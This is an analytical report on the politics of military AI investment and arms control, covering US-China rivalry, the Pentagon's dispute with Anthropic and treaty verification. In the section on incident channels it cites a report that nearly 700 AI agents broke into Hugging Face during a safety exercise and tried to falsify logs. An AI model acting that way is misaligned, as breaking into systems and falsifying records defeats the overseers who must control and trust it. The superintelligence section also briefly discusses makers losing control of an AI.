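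| Usefulness | Armies adopt tools that solve everyday problems, even without a strong rival | Armies without a strong rival feel little need to adopt |
| Prestige | Governments prefer weapons they can show off | Governments prefer weapons that work, and hide those a rival could counter |
| Economic policy | Governments buy from their own companies to create growth | Governments buy the best weapon, unless a foreign supplier might cut them off |

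### Companies and investors

The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects many such appeals. It draws on a 2026 paper in which its writer, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, argues that technology companies used the idea of a race with China to win contracts, investment and looser regulation.

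Wang had told a congressional panel that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States, and Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive gives similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's annual request for AI, narrowly counted, rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But the Pentagon may have bought the software because it was good. Not every pitch worked, either. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for general AI and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch.

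Companies also cannot have started the Pentagon's interest in AI, because at first the Pentagon had to seek their help. The Obama administration set up an office to build support in Silicon Valley, and Google left Project Maven in 2018. By 2026, however, several large technology companies were openly taking part in defence work, as Bego (2026) notes in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House.

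Bego's figures suggest that investors also came late. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion in venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. She attributes this largely to the promise of high government spending and to interest in how AI performs in battle, which the war in Ukraine had renewed. If she is right, the war raised defence budgets and venture capital followed, as a realist would expect.

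Investors in military AI have a reason to keep budgets for it high. Bego worries that companies and armed forces could become so dependent on each other that both feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush systems into use. She also notes growing doubts about whether the largest AI companies will earn back what they spend, and thinks governments may keep them in business for strategic reasons.

Military sales are worth relatively little to most of the big AI companies. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while the largest American technology companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. They probably gain more if talk of an AI race leads to lighter regulation. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the US government on the 2025 AI plan, partly to argue for looser copyright rules. Google told the same officials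 that in a global competition "policy decisions will determine the outcome", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that mixing economic goals with national security wins these companies the patronage of their own government and perhaps of others. A critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says that the real race to general AI is between companies, most of them American.

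American chip policy is the best evidence for the company explanation. The Biden administration restricted sales to China, with the support of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Trump administration then loosened the restrictions, as Nvidia wanted. A different group of companies and investors had gained influence, while the threat from China had not decreased. According to Transformer, three of Trump's main AI officials came from a circle of investors and companies that includes Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and Peter Thiel. This fits the prediction in the table, although the two administrations may also have sincerely disagreed about how to stay ahead of China.

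### Armed services and their budgets

Officers tend to see the threats that their own service is best equipped to meet. During the missile gap, the US Air Force, which would operate the new intercontinental missiles, gave much higher estimates of the Soviet arsenal than army and navy intelligence did. There was little evidence, and each service filled the gaps with assumptions that suited it, without anyone needing to lie.

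The Pentagon's drone budget for 2027 looks much as this explanation predicts. Nearly all the money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was to come from the one-off bill, so no service had to give up ships or aircraft to pay for it. Officials discussed cutting older weapons only as a fallback if the bill failed. The air force's new combat drones are also designed to fly beside piloted fighters, so the pilots stay. A realist could reply that fighters are still useful against China, and that a one-off bill was the quickest way to raise a large sum.

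Rivalry between the services explains delays better than it explains investment. A navy devoted to its battleships will be slow to build aircraft carriers, as Britain's was, and an air force run by pilots may be slow to replace pilots. Hegseth seems to expect such resistance, since he threatened to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

### Usefulness

Armed forces, like hospitals and banks, may want AI to work more efficiently. America's Project Maven and Israel's early use of AI in Gaza were both responses to too much surveillance data, and neither country was facing an enemy with advanced AI. Bego concludes that governments invest in military AI mainly because they expect it to save time, money and staff and to make their forces more effective, and that they are often trying to fix old weaknesses rather than reach the technological frontier.

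On this evidence, armies would buy AI even if their rivals had none. A realist could object that the United States had so much drone video only because it was fighting a war. That is true, but it only supports the undisputed point that states have armies because they have enemies.

The Pentagon's hurry is harder to explain by a desire for tools that work, since a buyer with that aim should first find out whether they do. The department set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its leading AI projects, but Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed the deadline and had said nothing about their status by mid-August. An official nevertheless boasted that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Four days is hardly enough to learn where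 a model fails. Fear of falling behind would explain this speed, but so would a wish to please a boss who measures it.

### Prestige and economic policy

Some weapons show that a country is modern and important, whatever they add to its defence. China's combat drones at the 2025 Beijing parade could have served this purpose, but parades are also a way to deter enemies, so the display does not reveal whether the motive was prestige or deterrence. Most military AI makes a poor status symbol, because software that sorts photographs is hard to put on display and governments keep their best cyber tools secret. Prestige may help to explain why leaders talk about "dominance" and why France fears missing out, but it probably accounts for little of the total spending.

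Economic motives have better support. British ministers speak of a "defence dividend", meaning that military spending on advanced technology will also bring jobs and growth. Silicon Valley, which grew partly through Cold War defence contracts, is a precedent. South Korean companies first made weapons mostly out of patriotism, according to Bego, but now they also have a large export business to protect. Turkey and Ukraine use their drone industries to win foreign partners.

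But a preference for domestic suppliers is weak evidence of an economic motive, because realists also expect states to avoid depending on others. The order in which governments gave their reasons is better evidence. Bego finds that efforts to build national AI industries were at first mainly economic, and that governments later came to see them as a matter of security. China followed roughly the same pattern, and the numerical targets in its 2017 AI plan were for industry. Governments may have started these programmes for growth and later expanded them out of fear.

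### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Between February and November 2026, the Pentagon tried to get rid of one of its most important AI suppliers while parts of the government kept using its products. The case is a useful test of the realist assumption that a state is a single actor.

The Department of Defense began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In negotiations over its use, the department wanted to be free to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic started with 25 pages of restrictions and eventually reduced them to two, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

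TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic argued current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, and worried about how AI surveillance would affect civil life. The Pentagon replied that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces operate. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argued that a supplier cannot expect to become embedded in military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

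NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the dispute was more about who decides how Claude is used than about a capability the Pentagon needed at the time. This looks like domestic politics, though a realist could say that a careful state keeps its options open in case a rival fields such weapons later.

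On 27 February, Hegseth ordered his department to declare Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide its technology. A threatened state has reason to force an essential supplier to cooperate or to replace an unreliable one, but treating the same company as essential and as a danger within a few days is much harder to explain in realist terms.

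The air campaign against Iran began the next day, with Claude running inside Maven. In March the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months. Claude was deeply embedded in military systems by then, so its usefulness explains this requirement well enough. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, which is what a realist would advise a state to do if it depended too much on one supplier.

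Two courts then gave very different accounts of why the Pentagon had acted. It had used two separate laws against Anthropic, so both rulings could stand:

- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. An internal Pentagon memo had given the company's dealings with the press as the reason for raising its risk level, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports.
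- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that was open about its limits, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

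Lin's account fits an explanation from domestic politics. Katsas's fits realism, because a state that must provide its own security has good reason to avoid weapons that a supplier can limit. Both could be partly right. A worry about reliability explains why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its weapons, but not why the president told every federal agency to stop using it. Lin said in an earlier ruling, in March, that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

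The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that spies on foreign communications, wanted to keep using Anthropic's technology. It was testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, to protect American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. A senior official who had recently left the government said shutting down Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

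The officials' fear of giving up a weapon while their rivals kept theirs fits realism better than anything else in the dispute. It also fits bureaucratic politics, because an agency that breaks into networks will naturally defend its best tool for doing so. But the agency did not always get its way, and parts of it lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

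In mid-July the US Air Force told many of its largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month it told them they could ignore the instruction for now, though this might change again depending on the lawsuits. No foreign threat appeared or disappeared in those weeks, so the reversal is easier to explain as a large organisation responding to its lawyers.

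Anthropic's behaviour does not fit the company explanation well. It told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. But it went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, and $200 million is 0.01 per cent of that. A reputation for caution may therefore be worth more to it than the Pentagon's business. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

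The dispute was still open at the end of November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has overturned similar rulings three times since 2018. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That ban is much wider than the two limits at the centre of the lawsuits.

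### The realist reply

Realists can reply that domestic groups succeed only because a foreign threat makes their case plausible. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The same tactic would not work with a country that few people see as a threat. Both sides in the Anthropic dispute appealed to national strength. The Pentagon said it needed weapons it could rely on, while former officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, argued that Anthropic's position strengthened America's global edge in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

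The 1990s support this reply. American arms companies wanted contracts as much as ever after the Soviet Union collapsed, but they had lost their best argument for them. Adjusted for inflation, military spending fell by roughly a third between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, and the industry shrank to a few large companies.

A threat can be plausible without being real, as the missile gap was. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argued that groups that benefit from arms and expansion exchange favours, then win public support for the resulting policies with exaggerated claims about security. If he is right, these groups partly create the threat that makes them persuasive, and it may become real if a rival responds.

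Neoclassical realists try to combine international and domestic causes. Gideon Rose, who named the approach in 1998, argued that a state's relative power sets the broad direction of its foreign policy, but that its response to outside pressures also depends on what its leaders believe and how much money and support they can raise. Randall Schweller used the idea to explain why divided countries often respond too weakly to danger. This explanation fits Taiwan well, since the government saw the threat clearly but the opposition controlled the legislature.

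The domestic term in Richardson's model adds to spending even when there is no rival, whereas a filter multiplies a state's response to a threat. Suppose a state faces a threat of 10 and spends 15. If the threat falls to 2, spending should fall to 7 if domestic pressure adds 5, but to 3 if domestic politics multiplies the threat by 1.5. A large change in the threat can therefore help to distinguish the two. The American cuts of the 1990s look more like addition, because the main enemy disappeared and about two-thirds of the spending remained. Offensive realists would answer that the United States was protecting its lead.

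Neoclassical realism risks being able to explain anything. If the NSA keeps Mythos, a neoclassical realist can point to the external threat, and if the Pentagon bans Claude, to the domestic politics that filter the state's response. Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik made this complaint in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), arguing that realists had borrowed so much from rival theories that little distinctive was left.

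The theory can be proved wrong only if it measures threat independently of how the state responds and predicts how domestic politics will shape that response. For example, it could claim that threats determine how much a state spends on military AI, while domestic politics determines which companies get the money and how soon. This claim would be wrong if safe countries with powerful technology companies spent as much, relative to their means, as threatened ones. It would also be wrong if a state's spending kept rising for years after its main rival had clearly weakened. Researchers cannot yet run the first test properly because they lack comparable spending figures.

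The Iran war made it easier for the government to carry on its quarrel with Anthropic. This counts against another version of the argument, in which domestic quarrels give way as danger grows. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict". The Pentagon did keep using Claude during the Iran campaign, and by November it had stopped using it for war. But removing software from military systems takes months anyway, so the continued use is weak evidence that the quarrel had eased.

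## When rivals can hold back

Domestic politics can speed up or delay investment in military AI, but even a government with no arms lobby would have to decide whether it could safely hold back when its rival might not hold back. Defensive realists think it sometimes can, while offensive realists doubt it. Rosato doubts it too, because he thinks the security dilemma almost always makes great powers compete. Cases of restraint help test these views if the states gave up something they wanted.

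### Arms control as self-help

Glaser considers his 1994 article *Realists as Optimists* a statement of defensive realism. He argued that many realists had drawn the wrong conclusion from self-help, the idea that a state can rely only on itself. Such a state should do whatever makes it safest, and sometimes that means making an agreement with its rival. Critics of arms control emphasise that the rival may cheat. Glaser replied that competing is risky too, because a state can lose an arms race, and that a state unsure of winning may sensibly prefer a guaranteed draw.

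His example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Suppose that each superpower needs 100 warheads to get through in retaliation, and expects 200 to survive a first strike. If one side builds defences that stop 60 per cent of incoming warheads, only 80 of the other's 200 will get through, and the other side will need 250 to survive instead. If both sides build defences and then add missiles, they will have paid for both without becoming any safer. Both can therefore want a ban on defences for purely selfish reasons.

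The treaty was also fairly easy to monitor, because a nationwide defence needed enormous radars that took years to build. In 1983 American satellites spotted one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never entered service.

Mearsheimer argued in the 1990s that states limit cooperation because they fear that a rival will gain more than they do or will cheat. Cheating over weapons is especially dangerous because a state that suddenly gains a military advantage can defeat its rival before the rival catches up. An offensive realist would therefore expect states to sign only agreements under which they give up little or gain an advantage.

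The history of the treaty partly supports this. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that the treaty's supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage. The American missile defence programme survived the Senate by a single vote in 1969, so the United States was partly trading away something it might have lost anyway.

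The United States also withdrew from the treaty in 2002, once it got in the way of American missile defence tests. By then Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been. In the summer of 2001, according to the Arms Control Association, the United States had told allies in a briefing that the tests would be "bumping up" against the treaty's limits within months. Offensive realism explains the withdrawal well, but it explains less well why the treaty lasted 30 years. The treaty is good evidence that great powers can accept an important limit for decades, as long as each expects to be worse off without it.

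### Signals that a greedy state would not send

States reach agreements more easily when each believes the other is peaceful, but a greedy state will also claim to be peaceful. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd proposes that states show peaceful intent through costly signals, which are steps a greedy state would not take.

For example, a state might pull tank divisions back from a border to win its neighbour's trust. Suppose this trust is worth 3 to a peaceful state and 4 to a greedy one, which would exploit it. For each division withdrawn, the peaceful state loses protection worth 0.5, while the greedy state loses a chance of conquest worth 2.5.

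| Divisions withdrawn | Net gain to a peaceful state | Net gain to a greedy state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Both would do it, so it proves nothing |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | Only a peaceful state would do it |
| 8 | −1 | −16 | Neither would do it |

Kydd applied the idea to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks, so withdrawing them made an invasion harder, even if Gorbachev did it because the Soviet economy could no longer support them.

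The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is a much weaker signal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first said it covered "any military decisions" involving AI, but also described it as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A drone that chose which tank to attack might not break the narrower rule. Neither president is likely to want a machine to start a war, so even a greedy state could agree to that rule while giving up almost nothing. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American chip restrictions, announced the same week, among the threats to the improved relationship.

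Costly signals are hard to find in military AI for two reasons. Software restraint is easy to reverse, so a greedy state can switch off a feature, win some trust and switch it on again. Restraint that is hard to reverse may hurt peaceful states as much as greedy ones. A country could build drones without the onboard computer that lets them find targets on their own, but jammers would then defeat those drones even if the country only wanted to defend itself. In the example above, if each step hurt both kinds of state equally, the greedy state would be more willing to take it, because it would gain more from being trusted.

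### What inspectors could and could not see

Inspection can partly replace trust between rivals. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspections rely on physical measurements like this, which experts from both sides can check. AI has no equivalent, because researchers' methods for working out what happens inside neural networks do not yet give answers that all experts would accept.

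| What a treaty might limit | What outsiders could check | What they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Sales by the few companies that make them | Smuggling, and what the chips are computing |
| Data centres | Construction and power use | Whether a model is for offices or for an army |
| Deployed weapons | The number and type of drones or launchers | Whether they can attack without approval |
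| Test ranges | Flights, swarms and live firing | Tests in simulation |
| Software | The copy that its owner shows them | Other copies |
| Updates | Very little once inspectors leave | New abilities installed overnight |

A treaty on hardware is therefore more practical than one on software, but a weapon's hardware reveals less than its software about what it will do. The United States had years of warning about the Krasnoyarsk radar, but it might have none before a rival updates a weapon's software.

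Inspectors may also learn too much. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. An inspection has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps the rival attack. A rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets, and an inspector who tested a targeting program might discover which camouflage fools it.

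Suppose a treaty on autonomous drones would benefit a state by 10 units. Letting inspectors count its drones would reduce that benefit by 3 because of lost secrecy, and letting them read the code would reduce it by 15. The state would accept the count but refuse to show the code. If its rival needs to see the code to know whether the drones comply, the two states cannot agree, even though both would like to stop building them.

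Katzke and Futerman also draw on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that two features of a technology make arms control harder. Inspectors have to look more closely when outsiders cannot tell its military and civilian uses apart, and a close look exposes more secrets when a country uses it throughout its economy and armed forces. AI has both features, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is "unlikely to succeed".

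This argument is convincing for tools like Maven but less so for some weapons. A treaty could, for instance, limit the number of armed drones of a certain size near a border without mentioning software. It would limit the damage the drones could do if they malfunctioned or attacked, though either side could still make its drones more autonomous.

### What states have agreed

States have made several agreements on military AI, but none of those below has legal force.

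| Agreement or process | What states agreed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | No way to check |
| US-China dialogue, May 2026 onwards | To discuss AI risks and set up a channel for incidents | No public definition of an incident |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI | The two governments describe it differently |
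| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | 20 principles for responsible military use | The United States and China did not sign |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | To draft an instrument within two years | Any member can block it |

The 2024 statement came from a meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), calls it a valuable precedent because rivals agreed on something essential to their survival. Both sides probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine decide on nuclear war.

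It also leaves much open, such as whether a president who keeps the final decision can base it on a warning or plan produced by AI. Sun Chenghao, a contributor to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He suggests that the two countries go through each step in launching a weapon, identify the risks and agree on which uses to rule out. He would also ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control.

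The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Xiao and colleagues. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that their teams had discussed AI. Five days later, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents. They planned another round of talks for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

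The dialogue has therefore continued through a change of American president and a trade dispute. But Kyle Chan of Brookings said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the ban on blinding lasers. Government experts had already agreed on elements of possible rules before the convention's review conference in Geneva, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference ended early on 21 November 2026. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. All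 128 members have to agree, so the conference compromised on two more years of work.

The experts will now draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding one by the end of 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that in October, 163 states supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, but it cannot force the remaining states to comply.

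Some observers want supporters to negotiate a treaty outside the convention. This would avoid a veto, but the states most likely to build these weapons could stay out. States negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines this way, and five of Russia's neighbours have left it since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost support from the most important states. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, more than 50 countries endorsed the document from The Hague in 2023 and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024. In A Coruña in February 2026, 35 countries signed, and the number later rose to 45, according to the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The United States supported the first two documents but not the third. RSIS considered it unclear whether there would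 be a fourth summit.

Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said in a Reuters report on the summit that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This fits the theory of costly signals, since states should be harder to persuade the more a promise limits what they can do. Tension between the United States and its European allies also made some delegations hesitate, so fear of rivals was not the only reason. Ukraine, South Korea and Pakistan all signed despite facing serious threats, but the declaration was non-binding and did not require them to give up any weapons.

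Other talks are starting even as these talks struggle. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) describe a new UN forum on military AI. But the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note, so any proposal for an AI treaty comes at a bad time for arms control.

### Whether the race is a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about restraint on superintelligence than on other AI. They accept two assumptions made by Americans who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states mainly want to survive. They argue that if both are true, a race would be reckless.

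A state that raced alone to build superintelligence might not gain much from winning. If superintelligence would let the United States overcome China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. An AI able to defeat great powers would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

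Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt) rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too, so even poor inspections could provide enough assurance.

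This result depends heavily on the payoff for being left behind. Katzke and Futerman say that a state at its rival's mercy faces the worst outcome of all, yet in their table this is only slightly worse than a mutual race. If its payoff were −50, the required chance would rise to 86 per cent. A mutual race should perhaps also have a lower payoff, since one side would lose. If each side had an even chance of 2 or −50, the average payoff from racing would be −24 and the required chance would be 76 per cent. Trust could still solve the problem, but it would need much better inspections.

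They also give an example in which the United States builds superintelligence despite the danger. It thinks that building it carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that not building it leaves a 20 per cent risk that China will. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the risk from China to below 10 per cent.

The argument is weaker if either state is greedy. An offensive realist might value permanent military dominance above mutual restraint, which would recreate the prisoner's dilemma. The argument also requires governments to agree that the dangers are real. A president who was confident that the US could control superintelligence and deter an attack on its data centres could prefer to race even if China held back. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, trust is the central problem in only one of four possible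 worlds.

Katzke and Futerman think that a secret superintelligence project would be hard to hide because it would need exceptionally large data centres. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make hiding it easier. Companies also build very large data centres, so outsiders could mistake such a project for ordinary business. Auditors, whistle-blowers and controls built into chips could help, but governments would have to agree to most of these before knowing how well they worked.

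A government that doubts superintelligence is possible could still see a case for restraint. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and could help turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war. But such a government would be deciding whether to limit drones and targeting software, which are useful now and hard to inspect.

### Measures that do not require trust

Even states that expect the worst of each other can benefit from some agreements, such as a communication channel for AI incidents, because neither side gains from a war started by a software fault. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify logs. If agents like these entered a Chinese power grid, the Chinese government might reasonably suspect an attack.

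The two governments still have to decide what to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing them. Chan expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

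A hostile state could use the channel to pass off a real attack as an accident, so messages should contain something the other side can test. If the United States identified the runaway agents and explained how to block them, China could try the block without believing anything else the United States said. But the explanation would reveal something about how the agents worked, and Triolo thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how well the two countries protect sensitive information.

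Hotlines also fail if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular contact between technical staff might be more dependable in a crisis than a call between politicians, who may refuse to talk to show anger.

Rules of behaviour can prevent some incidents. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks on each other's ships. Each side could see for itself whether the other complied. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could, for example, require uncrewed boats to stay a certain distance from other navies' ships. A boat that came too close would have broken the rule whatever its software was meant to do, so inspectors would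 not need to read any code.

Sharing testing standards is riskier. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. Each could use a better test on its own systems without knowing whether the other had adopted it. But a test that finds faults in a weapon also helps its owner improve it. The United States might be willing to help China stop its air defences from mistaking airliners for missiles, as Iran's did in 2020. It would have much less reason to share a test that improved software for finding submarines.
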